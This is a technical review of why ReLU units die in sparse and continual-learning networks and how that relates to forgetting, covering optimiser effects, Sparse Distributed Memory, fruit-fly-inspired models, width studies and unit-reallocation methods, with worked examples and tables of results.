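The learning rate in the agents was 0.00025, so $\eta n$ is about 0.78 for a unit in the first trained layer, which has 3,136 inputs, and 0.016 in the second, which has 64. In Breakout the first layer lost a median of 75% of its units and the second lost 27%, as the argument predicts. The first layer lost more under 12 of 15 ways of counting live units. But with a trained encoder, the two layers had the same numbers of inputs as before and kept 53 and 56 of their 64 units, so many inputs alone are evidently not enough to kill a unit.

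If the argument is right, doubling the number of inputs should halve the learning rate that keeps a given number of units alive, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Norton measured 1.16 in image classifiers, or 0.92 without the widest input. In the sparse autoencoders, the exponent was 0.67, just outside the 0.7 to 1.3 range the test required. Norton then found a flaw in the design: the smaller inputs were random mixtures of GPT-2's activity, while the full-size inputs kept the original coordinates, and Adam's steps depend on the coordinates. After a random rotation of the full-size inputs, the exponent was 0.97, but a correction made after a failed test is weaker evidence than passing the original test.

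Norton also divided the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49, the ratio of 3,136 to 64. In Breakout, 36–46 units stayed alive instead of 9–26, yet the agents scored lower than every agent at the usual rate. In Pong, 34–41 units stayed alive instead of 3–6, but no agent reached a score of 0 in 50 million steps, and only one of the six at the usual rate did. The lower rate may have slowed the layer's learning, so these scores do not show that the extra live units were useless.

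These results come from small networks, and most agent settings had one run per encoder. Three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by up to 7 live units. Except in the autoencoders, changing the offset also changed, or may have changed, the size of the inputs, which affects how far a step moves the sum. Norton sometimes switched off units and let the agent play again to check whether it relied on the units counted as live. The check failed in three experiments, and Norton did not run it on the Pong agents. An earlier study by Norton treated the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity. The Pong result overturns that conclusion, since the same game ended with 3 or 63 live units depending on the offset.

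The example with 1,000 inputs suggests that a large offset makes large steps more harmful. Norton did not test this, but Simon and colleagues have some evidence for it. The share of dead units in their autoencoders varied widely with the learning rate, but stayed low across the same range of learning rates when they subtracted the mean.

### Why the push is often downwards

The step-size argument gives the distance that a unit's input sum can move but not the direction. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, show that in a ReLU network with random starting weights, the first steps lower the sums of active units on average. Suppose a unit's output $h$ reaches the network's output through a random weight that is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and the target is 1. The average squared error is

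$$\tfrac12(0.5h-1)^2 + \tfrac12(-0.5h-1)^2 = 1 + 0.25h^2,$$

which is lowest when the unit is silent. A random contribution to the output is on average worse than none. If the unit's inputs come from another ReLU layer, they are non-negative, so lowering the sum means lowering the weights. The weights drift towards negative values, and more sums fall below zero.

Shvetsov and colleagues observed this drift even in networks trained on random inputs with random targets. It was faster with momentum and larger at higher learning rates, and most of it happened in the first steps. In most of the networks they measured, 60–80% of the input sums were negative, though this isn't the share of units that were dead. Their results could also explain Norton's comparison of the two trained layers. Earlier ReLU layers accumulated more negative weights than later ones, so more units should also die in the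 first layer under this explanation. Norton's measurement can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

In a sequence of tasks, the downward push on units returns when the task changes. By the end of a task, an active unit's outgoing weights favour the answers that were right for that task. When the labels change, the unit contributes to confident errors, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to lower its output. Nakatsuka and Kubo derived this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and then tracked real networks. In the first 200 updates after a switch, the average input sum fell in 82–100% of live units. Their formula predicted the direction of the push correctly for at least 90% of units with most activation functions, but it predicted only 13–60% of the push's size.

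More units also died at a higher learning rate. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that after 500 tasks of Continual ImageNet, 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 49% at 0.0001. They used only Adam, so it is unclear whether other optimisers would kill as many units.

Subtracting the mean removes only the first part of the change in $m$. When Nakatsuka and Kubo centred the inputs of every layer in a convolutional network, the biases fell instead, and in one set of runs 77–88% of the units were dead after 30 tasks. The outcome depended strongly on numerical precision.

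### Stale momentum

An optimiser with momentum can keep changing a unit's weights after the unit has become inactive. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, each weight has a velocity. At every step, the new velocity is 0.9 times the old one plus the current gradient, and the weight decreases by the learning rate times the new velocity. If a weight receives three gradients of 1, its velocities are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so it moves 5.6 times the learning rate. If the unit then becomes inactive, the gradient is zero, but the velocity shrinks by only a tenth per step, to 2.44, then 2.20. Over ten inactive steps, the weight moves another 15.9 times the learning rate. Under SGD without momentum, it would have moved 3 times the learning rate while the unit was active and stayed still afterwards.

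Bricken and colleagues call this stale momentum because the optimizer's running average consists of gradients from inputs that no longer activate the unit. If those gradients were lowering the unit's input sum, that sum falls further.

A unit that has never been active has no stored gradients to move it, but some forms of weight decay can revive it. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves that a dead ReLU unit stays dead under Adam, but the proof excludes an older form of weight decay, which under Adam moves every weight towards zero by about the same amount. For example, if all inputs are 1 and the weights are 0.5, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the sum is −0.1 and the unit is inactive. Moving each weight 0.1 towards zero raises the sum to +0.1, which activates the unit. With SGD and momentum, this older decay can also revive a dead unit by making its weights overshoot zero and change sign. With momentum 0.9,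 this requires the learning rate times the decay strength to exceed about 0.0026, roughly 50 times the value for common settings such as a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005.

A second effect comes from the division in Adam and RMSProp, a related optimiser that divides each gradient by the root of the average square but has no momentum. During a long silence, the average of the squared gradients decays almost to zero. When a gradient $g$ finally arrives, RMSProp with a decay of 0.99 sets the average to $0.01g^2$, so the step is

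$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{0.01\,g^2}} = 10 \text{ learning rates}$$

for positive $g$. Under Adam, with decays of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.999 for its square, the first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 learning rates. Momentum then carries the weight on. Even if the unit is silent again from the next step, this one gradient moves the weight about 32 learning rates in total, whereas in steady training it would account for about one. The limit of about one learning rate per step therefore fails for units that are rarely active, which are common in a sparse layer.

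The Adam figure depends on the slow decay rate, which Bricken and colleagues give as 0.999 in their explanation but 0.99 in their list of settings. With 0.99, the first step would be only as large as the learning rate.

One experiment compared four optimisers in a top-k network trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Training began with every unit active and gradually reduced the number of active units to k.

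| Optimiser | Moves silent units? | First step after a long silence | Deaths once top-k was fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | not amplified | no continuing deaths |
| SGD with momentum | yes | not amplified | none |
| RMSProp | no | 10 learning rates | continuing |
| Adam | yes | 3.2 learning rates | continuing |

Bricken and colleagues attribute the deaths more to the oversized steps after a silence than to movement during it, because RMSProp killed units without moving silent ones. SGD with momentum did move silent units but killed none. They also found that updates to silent units were 5–10 times smaller than the average update to active ones. Their inputs and weights have length 1, which keeps gradients small. They expect that SGD with momentum would also take steps large enough to kill units if gradients were above 1.

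In this network, too low a learning rate under plain SGD left units dead because they had not moved close enough to the data by the time the competition began. The number of dead units then jumped once and levelled off, while under Adam and RMSProp it kept rising.

An ordinary ReLU network trained on the same pixels lost up to 95% of its units under Adam or RMSProp, and none under SGD, with or without momentum. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a network can lose almost an entire layer with little effect on its accuracy on a single task.

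Later work also finds more deaths under Adam. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found far more dead units in ResNet-18 with Adam than with SGD with momentum, and attribute the difference mainly to Adam's settings, including its two decay rates. In *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026), image networks trained with Adam gave the same output for every coin. After a few layers, most of the sums entering the ReLU were negative, which did not happen with SGD with momentum. Neither result establishes that the steps Adam takes after a unit goes silent caused the deaths.

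### When the layers below are still changing

A unit can also die because the data moves away from it. In the earlier example, with units at 10, 40, 90 and 180 degrees, inputs between 0 and 20 degrees and a top-1 rule, only the unit at 10 degrees is live. Suppose training in the layers below shifts the inputs to between 30 and 50 degrees. If the shift is slow, the live unit can follow. If it is faster than the unit can learn, the unit at 40 degrees wins on every input, so it revives and the unit at 10 degrees dies, though neither has changed its weights.

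Bricken and colleagues could train a top-k layer with no dead units on frozen features from a convolutional network, but they encountered many dead units when they trained the layer and the network together. In joint training on CIFAR-10, smaller values of k left a larger share of units dead and lowered accuracy. With k of at least 250, the network was as accurate as one with an ordinary ReLU layer, whether the layer had 1,000 or 10,000 units. On a harder dataset of downsized ImageNet photos, even k = 2,500 in a layer of 10,000 units lowered accuracy.

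They counted units that were silent on all validation images, so some of these units may still have responded to training images. They think the changing inputs caused the deaths, but did not test this separately. Another possible cause is their rule that weights cannot be negative. In some joint training runs, this rule set so many weights to zero that training failed.

Nakatsuka and Kubo directly measured the effect of the lower layers in a convolutional network trained on a sequence of tasks with random labels. After a task switch, the average input sum fell in 84–100% of the units in the last hidden layer, and the layers below accounted for 97–100% of the fall. The sums recovered within the task. This network used leaky ReLU, which passes a small gradient when the sum is negative, so its units could still learn while their sums were low. An ordinary ReLU unit that was silent on every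 input could have become active again only if the layers below changed its inputs.

That seems to have happened in Norton's agents with a trained encoder. In Pong, the number of live units fell to 16–23 of 64 within the first half-million steps and later rose to 63 or 64. Meanwhile, the encoder reduced the offset of its output from at least 24 to about 0.4. Norton did not test whether the falling offset revived the units.

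## Why fewer live units can mean more forgetting

A network can lose most of a layer and still do well on a single task, as the ReLU network with up to 95% dead units did. Dead units do more harm when a network learns several tasks in sequence, because each new task has to use live units. If few are left, most of them already serve an older task, and training on the new task overwrites what they store. Bricken and colleagues give this as the reason dead units make a sparse network forget.

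### A model with random recruitment

Suppose a layer has $L$ live units and each task uses 100 of them, chosen at random. A unit that serves the first task escapes the second with probability $1 - 100/L$. Every later task is a fresh draw, so after $t$ later tasks the expected share of the first task's units that no other task has retrained is

$$\left(1-\frac{100}{L}\right)^{t}.$$

| Live units | Units that two tasks share, on average | First task's units still untouched after four later tasks |
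|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 200 | 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 20 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 96% |

A layer of 1,000 units with 80% dead has 200 live units. It keeps 6% of the first task's units, compared with 66% if all 1,000 were live, even when the same number of units is active for each input. Extra live units help less as the layer grows. Going from 200 to 1,000 live units raises the share kept by 60 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 30.

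Guha and Lakshman (2024) use the same calculation as one step in a proof about forgetting in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*. In their set-up, each of $W$ units takes part in a task with probability $\alpha$, so two consecutive tasks share $\alpha^2 W$ units on average. Setting $\alpha = 100/L$ and $W = L$ gives the middle column of the table.

A top-k rule does not choose at random, though. It picks the units whose weights match the input best, so similar inputs activate similar sets of units. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, give an approximate upper limit for a layer of $n$ units with random weights. If two inputs have cosine similarity $s$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), the number of units active for both is at most about

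$$k\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1-s}.$$

With k = 100 and 1,000 units, the limit is 10 shared units for unrelated inputs, 32 at a similarity of 0.5 and 79 at 0.9. With 200 units, the limits are 50, 71 and 93. Extra units therefore do much less to separate tasks with similar inputs.

Sharing units can also be useful, because a new task may need what the network learned on an old one. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a network with two hidden units that learned two tasks in turn. For each task, a separate fixed "teacher" network with one hidden unit supplied the right answers. Each task also had its own output weights, so one hidden unit per task was enough to solve both perfectly. After the first task, one unit matched the first teacher and the other did almost nothing.

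The outcome depended on how similar the teachers were. When they were identical, the network kept using the trained unit and forgot little. When they were unrelated, the spare unit learned the new task and the trained one barely changed. Forgetting was worst in between, where gradient descent partly retrained the old unit and used the spare one to fit the rest. Random recruitment doesn't account for this pattern. The spare unit had learned nothing but, unlike a dead one, could still learn. If it had been dead, the network would have had to retrain its only working unit on the second task, however different the tasks were.

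The model also counts a unit as lost once another task has trained it, which is too strict. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) reports that when features share directions in a layer, the overlap makes a feature vulnerable mainly while its representation is weak and recent. Features that had built up strength survived better. The last column of the table therefore does not predict accuracy.

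### The Sparse Distributed Memory network

The best-known test of the recruitment argument is the network that Bricken and colleagues built from Sparse Distributed Memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In Kanerva's model, every unit has a store and an address, which is a point in the space of possible inputs. Writing a pattern adds it to the stores of all units whose addresses are near the pattern. Reading adds up the stores of all units whose addresses are near the query. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit's incoming weights serve as its address and its outgoing weights as its store.

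Kanerva's addresses are random and never change. Real data fills only a small part of the input space, so many of these units would never take part. Bricken and colleagues let training move the addresses towards the data and added several constraints:

- A top-k activation, usually with k = 10, subtracts the largest dropped value from the values it keeps.
- At the start of training every unit is active, and k then falls gradually to its final value.
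- Inputs and incoming weights have length 1, and neither layer has biases.
- Weights and inputs are non-negative.
- The optimiser is SGD without momentum, to avoid stale momentum.

The network stores no old examples and gets no information about which task an image belongs to.

Bricken and colleagues tested it on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, in the class-incremental setting. They trained the network on each pair for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), a large number meant to provoke forgetting. The network received 256 numbers for each image instead of raw pixels. These came from a ConvMixer, a separate image network that had been trained to classify ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images, and then frozen.

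They then pre-trained the sparse network on ImageNet32 in this form, reset its output weights and trained it on the five pairs. The units had therefore spread out over general image features before the first task. The frozen ConvMixer also kept the layer's inputs from shifting.

The table gives the final accuracy over all ten classes for networks with 10,000 hidden units, averaged over five random ways of pairing the classes.

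| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU network, no protection | 21% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 44% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65% |
| Memory aware synapses | 67% |
| Sparse Distributed Memory network | 71% |
| Fruit-fly model | 82% |
| Sparse Distributed Memory network + memory aware synapses | 84% |
| Sparse Distributed Memory network + elastic weight consolidation | 86% |
| Training on all classes at once | 93% |

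The ReLU network retained little more than the last pair. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Memory aware synapses and synaptic intelligence do the same with other estimates of importance. All three require information about where one task ends and the next begins. Bricken and colleagues tuned these methods carefully, which made them strong competitors. On split MNIST, for example, elastic weight consolidation reached 63% accuracy, up from about 20% in an earlier comparison.

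Adding elastic weight consolidation to the sparse network raised accuracy by 15 percentage points without adding units. Bricken and colleagues explain that the sparse layer limits which units change, while elastic weight consolidation protects individual weights within those units. If so, much of the sparse network's forgetting without elastic weight consolidation came from changes to units that several tasks shared.

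### The fruit-fly model

The best model after the combinations imitates how fruit flies learn to approach or avoid smells. The fly has 50 types of input neuron feeding about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each connected at random to about six of those types. A single inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. Shen and colleagues copy this with a hidden layer that has fixed random connections, about 40 times as many units as inputs, and a top-k rule.

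Only the outgoing weights learn. When an example of class $m$ arrives, the weight from each active unit $i$ to output $m$ grows by a step in proportion to the unit's output, up to a ceiling of 1:

$$v_{mi} \leftarrow \min(1,\; v_{mi} + \beta h_i).$$

All other weights stay the same. Suppose a unit is active for both cats and cows. When the network learns cows, the unit's weight to the output "cow" rises, and its weight to "cat" does not change. Ordinary training would also lower the weight to "cat", because "cat" is the wrong answer for a picture of a cow. Under the fly's rule, a new task can reuse a unit without erasing what it stored, which the recruitment model rules out. The network can still get worse at recognizing cats, because the shared unit now supports both answers.

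Shen and colleagues tested sparse activity and the fly's learning rule separately on 20 classes of digits and clothing, which the network saw two at a time. The sparse layer reached 75% accuracy with the fly's rule and 54% with ordinary training of the output weights. Two versions without sparse activity averaged 7%. In further tests, lowering the weights to wrong answers sped up learning at first but also sped up forgetting, especially for similar digits such as 3 and 5.

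The fixed random layer needs many units because it cannot move them towards the data. When Bricken and colleagues reduced the fly model from 10,000 units to 1,000, its accuracy fell from 82% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 58% to 36% on CIFAR-100, which they split into 50 tasks.

### Removing one part at a time

Bricken and colleagues also ran ablations, again on Split CIFAR-10, in which they changed one part of the Sparse Distributed Memory network and kept the rest the same. These networks had 1,000 units and k = 10.

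| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| SGD with momentum | 54% |
| Kept values left as they are, without subtraction ("masking") | 38% |
| k fixed from the start | 35% |
| Adam | 23% |
| RMSProp | 20% |
| Weights and inputs not scaled to length 1 | 20% |
| Biases in the hidden layer | 20% |
| Biases in the output layer | 20% |

The hidden-layer changes that lowered accuracy to 20% let a few units win the competition almost regardless of the input. Bricken and colleagues call these units greedy. Suppose an input has length 1. Unit A's weights point in the same direction as the input and have length 1, so its input sum is 1. Unit B's weights point 60 degrees away but have length 3, so its sum is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5. B wins even though A matches the input perfectly. B also beats every unit of length 1 on any input within about 70 degrees of its own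 direction. If B's weights had length 1 too, its sum would be only 0.5 and A would win. A large positive bias gives a unit a similar advantage, because it adds the same amount to the sum on every input.

In the network without the length rule, Bricken and colleagues found 13 greedy units, some active for up to half of all inputs. These units were active in every task, so training on each task overwrote their weights.

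### Is the number of live units the cause?

The ablation that best fits the recruitment argument fixes k from the start, which leaves many units dead and lowers accuracy from 63% to 35%. However, lowering k gradually also affects where the units sit. Every unit is active at first, so each one moves close to the data and can then specialise in a part of it. Without this phase, fewer units survive and they sit in different places, so the lower accuracy could come from either change.

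Masking left no more dead units than subtraction during pre-training, but more units were silent during each of the five tasks, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may explain why masking led to more forgetting. Subtraction also makes the weight updates smaller. In a region that many units cover, the strongest dropped unit is nearly as strong as the winners, so subtracting its activation leaves the winners' outputs close to zero, and their outgoing weights barely change. Bricken and colleagues compare this to a learning rate that adapts to the input, which would reduce forgetting even if the number of silent units stayed the same.

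Another comparison is evidence against the number of live units being the main factor. For this comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained five networks using SGD with momentum and measured how specialised their units were. For each unit, they computed the entropy of the classes that activated it, which is low if the unit responds to one class and high if it responds equally to all. They averaged this over the units, giving more weight to those that were active more often.

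| Network | Dead units | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | few | 0.99 | 54% |
| With masking | few | 1.36 | 35% |
| Plain top-k, with none of the other parts | 55% | 1.48 | 29% |
| Weights and inputs not scaled to length 1 | 18% | 1.96 | 20% |
| ReLU | few | 2.25 | 21% |

The network without the length rule had about 820 live units and the plain top-k network about 450. Under the recruitment model, they would keep 59% and 37% of the first task's units, respectively, yet the network with more live units forgot more. The prediction fails because the model treats all live units as equally likely to be used, while in this network 13 greedy units accounted for much of the activity. A unit that wins on one input in a million counts as live but barely changes how much the tasks overlap. Having many live units didn't prevent overlap in the ReLU network either, since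 nearly all its units were live and nearly all of those were active for every task.

Entropy followed accuracy much more closely than the share of dead units did. But the comparison covers only five networks, and entropy was measured at the end of training, so it may partly be a result of forgetting.

The ablation with Adam supports the same conclusion. Pre-training on the ConvMixer's output left no dead units under Adam or RMSProp, but both networks still forgot almost everything. Bricken and colleagues think the distorted updates had left fewer units close to the data. Units may also have died during the five tasks, so this result alone does not prove that forgetting can happen with every unit alive. Biases in the output layer are a clearer example. The network gave large biases to the two classes it was currently learning, so it chose one of them for nearly every image. Its accuracy fell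 to 20%, and no hidden unit had to die or be overwritten for this to happen.

None of these ablations changes only the number of live units. A cleaner experiment would switch off several different shares of units, chosen at random, in one trained network before the first task and compare the forgetting at each share. The closest experiments vary the width of the layer.

### Wider layers

Bricken and colleagues ran their network with 1,000 and with 10,000 units at k = 10 on four datasets.

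| Dataset | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39% | 43% |
| MNIST | 53% | 53% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 53% | 52% |

On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 with pre-training, using ten times as many units raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network did almost as well, at 70%, when k was set to 1. The digit and clothing networks trained directly on pixels, without pre-training, so some of their extra units may have been dead. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 without pre-training, where accuracy was 56% with 1,000 units and 77% with 10,000, though k was also different, at 1 for the smaller network and 10 for the larger.

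Guha and Lakshman tested a much wider range of widths, in ReLU networks without a top-k rule. The tasks were MNIST digits rotated by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, and they measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. As a single hidden layer grew from 32 to 65,536 units, the drop shrank from 37.7 to 26.7 points. For clothing images, it shrank from 46.0 to 44.6 points. On photographs of house numbers, width made little difference with one hidden layer and increased forgetting with two or three.

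Guha and Lakshman attribute the gain to smaller weight changes. Relative to their size, the weights of a wide network move less from where they start. Width did not help by keeping tasks apart, because all units in these networks could take part in every task. Their upper limit on forgetting is proportional to $W^{-\beta}$, where $W$ is the width and the measured $\beta$ is 0.31 for digits and 0.12 for clothing. Doubling the width lowers the limit by only about 19% for digits and 8% for clothing.

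Guha and Lakshman also ran a version in which only a random 10% of units took part in each task. With 16,384 units, forgetting on the rotated digits fell from 27.9 points to 0.2. This setup matches the recruitment model almost exactly, so about a third of the first task's units would have been retrained after four later tasks. Partial overlap can therefore be nearly harmless. However, the test was easy because they switched on the right units for each task at test time and because all five tasks used the same ten digits. In a class-incremental test, the network would have to find the right units from the image alone.

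Other studies conflict on whether wider networks forget less. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trace the conflict to how much the units change during training. In "lazy" training, the units' responses to the data stay close to their starting values, and the network learns mostly by combining them differently. In "rich" training, the units learn new features. How the weights and learning rate scale with width determines which kind of training occurs as the network grows.

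Graldi and colleagues trained image networks on Split CIFAR-10 and found that wider ones forgot less only when the extra width made training lazier. When they scaled the networks so that the units kept learning features at any width, the extra width did not reduce forgetting. A theoretical paper, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), also finds that width reduces forgetting in the lazy regime if training stops early. Graldi and colleagues found that long training pushes a network out of that regime. The Sparse Distributed Memory network trained for 2,000 epochs per task, so it was probably far from lazy, and its extra units could help mainly by keeping the tasks apart.

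Greater width can also reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) compares networks with about the same number of weights on split MNIST. A network with three layers of 1,050 units forgot less than one with four layers of 800 (26.8 points against 42.1), but its average accuracy on new tasks was lower (79% against 84%). Depth changed along with width, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of units alone.

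### Later tests of the same recipe

Other researchers have confirmed that the top-k activation with subtraction reduces forgetting. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) reports that an ordinary fully connected layer with this activation beat popular methods that penalise weight changes, and attributes most of that success to the activation.

Keskinen (2024), in *Hard ASH*, tested several sparse activations on split MNIST with 1,000 hidden units. Subtraction beat masking by 3 to 11 points under all five optimisers, but the optimisers ranked in nearly the reverse of their earlier order.

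| Optimiser, with top-k and subtraction | Bricken and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Keskinen, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 63% | 52% |
| SGD with momentum | 54% | 66% |
| Adam | 23% | 72% |
| RMSProp | 20% | 75% |

Keskinen got the best result, 76%, with Adagrad, an optimiser that steadily reduces the step size of each weight. The two experiments differ in more than the dataset. Keskinen trained for one epoch per task instead of 2,000, did not pre-train, and tuned each optimiser for this test, which led to very small learning rates for Adam (around 0.00001). With small steps and little training, a reawakened unit's oversized updates have less chance to do damage. So Adam does not always make a sparse network forget, even if it did in the original ablation. The length rule also mattered much less. Scaling the incoming weights to length 1 added only 1 to 2 points in Keskinen's preliminary runs, whereas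 removing the rule for both weights and inputs lowered the original network's score by 43 points.

When tasks use separate units, a new task cannot build on what earlier ones learned. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports that raising the share of active units in a sparse layer from 5% to 25%, which increases overlap between tasks, improved accuracy on a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks from 40.9% to 42.9% and slightly reduced forgetting.

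Xue, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory*, tried to restore some sharing. While the network learns a new task, an extra loss keeps its outputs, and the activity of the units the previous task used most, close to those of a copy saved before the task began. With 10,000 units on Split CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71% to 81%, and the average drop on earlier tasks shrank from 18 to 12 points. The 71% baseline matches the figure Bricken and colleagues published, so it may not be a fresh run. Applying the extra loss to all hidden units worked almost as well as applying it only to the most used ones (80.6% against 80.8%), which suggests that selecting units contributed little.

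Xue and colleagues also tested the original network with image features from a different pre-trained network. It reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the extra loss raised this to 80.2%. They also ran a harder test, with 200 classes of small photos split into ten tasks. The original network reached 13.4% and the version with the extra loss reached 25.0%, while four other methods, including elastic weight consolidation, stayed below 8.5%.

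## Dead units, free units and units that hold old memories

After several tasks, many units in a sparse layer are silent on the current data. Some are dead, some are free to learn a new task, and some store an earlier task, so the number of live units alone doesn't determine how much capacity the layer has for new learning.

### Three kinds of silent unit

Suppose a network has learned task A, is now learning task B and will later learn task C. Every input is (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (0, 0, 1) in C. One layer contains a dead unit with weights (−1, −1, −1), a free unit with weights (−1, −1, 1) and a resting unit with weights (1, −1, −1). On B's data, all three have an input sum of −1, output zero and get no gradient, so measuring their activity during B cannot distinguish them. They differ only on data from A, which activates the resting unit, and data from C, which activates the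 free unit.

| Unit | Active on old tasks' data? | Active on the new task's data? | Can the new task train it? | What a reset destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | no | no | no | nothing |
| Free | no | yes, for some inputs | yes | nothing |
| Resting | yes | only if the new task resembles an old one | only if active, and at the old task's expense | part of an old task |

Whether a unit that is silent on A and B is dead or free depends on data the network has not seen yet. In practice the distinction matters little, because new random weights will usually turn a dead unit into a free one. Mistaking a resting unit for a dead or free one does more harm. The old data is usually gone by the time a method has to tell them apart, so the method has to record which units a task uses while that task's data is still available. *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) similarly argues that a rule without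 a memory cannot find the parts of a network that a returning task used before.

Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, measured what a network loses when units that currently do little are deleted. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of images, then changed the mix so that most tasks used digits or letters, one task in twenty used old Japanese characters, and the other two kinds never appeared again. Every 100 training steps, they divided a fixed budget among each layer's units according to how much the layer above used them. One version of the network deleted units whose share stayed too low. The other set the original units aside with their weights unchanged, and brought a unit back once it would again receive at least an average share.

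Setting units aside instead of deleting them raised the final accuracy on the rare characters by 3.8 to 4.6 points under Adam and by 1.2 to 2.2 points under SGD. Under Adam, units came back 122–151 times in each task with the rare characters, but only 3–8 times in a task with digits or letters. The networks were small and the images simple, and a unit with a low share may not be completely silent. Still, the units that came back did so as expected of resting units.

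The same experiment shows roughly how well a unit's current use indicates whether it is safe to delete. Before changing the mix, Jin and Li silenced each unit in turn to see which kind of image it mattered for. After 100 tasks in one setting under Adam, the rule had removed 98% of the units that mattered for no kind of image and 67% of those that served images that no longer appeared. But it had also removed 44% of the units that served the digits and letters still in use.

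### Setting units aside for later tasks

Several methods make units inactive on purpose, so that later tasks have somewhere to learn. Golkar and colleagues call theirs Continual Learning via Neural Pruning. It works in four steps:

1. Train the network on a task with a penalty on the size of the weights, which encourages many units to become inactive.
2. Compute each unit's average output over the task's data. Units above a threshold count as active, and the rest as inactive.
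3. Freeze the weights between active units, and set every weight that leads from an inactive unit to an active one to zero.
4. Give the weights that lead into inactive units new random values, and train only those on the next task.

After the third step, an active unit gets its input only from other active units, through frozen weights. Training the inactive units on the next task therefore can't affect it, and the old task's outputs stay exactly the same. Connections from active to inactive units remain, so new units can build on what old tasks learned. With a threshold of zero, only dead units would count as inactive, and the fourth step would make them trainable again for the next task.

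This protection works only if the task an image belongs to is known, so that the network can use that task's output layer or, if all tasks share one output layer, only that task's units in the last hidden layer.

A higher threshold leaves more units for later tasks but removes some that the current task uses a little. Golkar and colleagues manage this trade-off with what they call graceful forgetting. They choose a margin, usually between 0.05% and 2%, and keep the version of the network with the fewest active units among those whose validation accuracy is within that margin of the best. Accuracy on a task drops by a small, known amount right after the network learns it, and does not drop again later.

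They tested the method on ten versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, using a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units. Average accuracy was 98.42%, compared with 98.48% for networks trained on one version each and 97.0% for elastic weight consolidation. After ten tasks the network used 18% of the first hidden layer and 40% of the second.

### The arithmetic of a fixed layer

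Tasks could not share units in the second layer, so each new task used up about the same fraction of it, 4%. At that rate the layer should be full after 25 tasks, and Golkar and colleagues found that the network could learn about 25.

Each task might instead use up a fixed share of the units that are still free. If that share is 15%, a fraction $0.85^t$ of the layer is still free after $t$ tasks, or about 20% after ten. The table compares the two patterns in a layer of 1,000 units.

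| Task | Units it claims at 15% of the remainder | Free afterwards | Free afterwards if every task claims 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 850 | 960 |
| 5 | 78 | 444 | 800 |
| 10 | 35 | 197 | 600 |
| 20 | 7 | 39 | 200 |
| 25 | 3 | 17 | 0 |

If each task claims the same number of units, the layer works normally until it is full. If each task claims a fixed share of the free units, the layer never quite fills up, but the twentieth task gets only 7 new units, compared with 150 for the first. Dead units make both problems occur sooner unless the method gives them new weights. If 800 of the 1,000 units were dead and stayed dead, claims of 40 units would fill the layer after five tasks, and under the 15% rule the tenth task would get 7 units instead of 35.

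Both patterns hold only if the number of units a task uses does not depend on what earlier tasks learned. Golkar and colleagues found that it did in a wider convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and then on groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. A unit in a convolutional layer is a filter, a small set of weights applied across the whole image. The first layer needed no new filters after the second task, while the fourth was still adding them at the last task. Early layers detect simple patterns that many tasks can share, so a network for continual learning needs most of its spare units in the later layers.

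### Inhibition between neighbouring units

Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars took a different approach in *Selfless Sequential Learning* (2018). They start from methods that protect important weights, such as elastic weight consolidation and memory aware synapses. These methods have a drawback, which is that one task can spread over much of the network and leave few free units. To prevent this, they add a penalty to the loss that makes units inhibit each other during training:

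$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i\neq j} e^{-(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)}\; e^{-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}}\; h_i(x_m)\,h_j(x_m).$$

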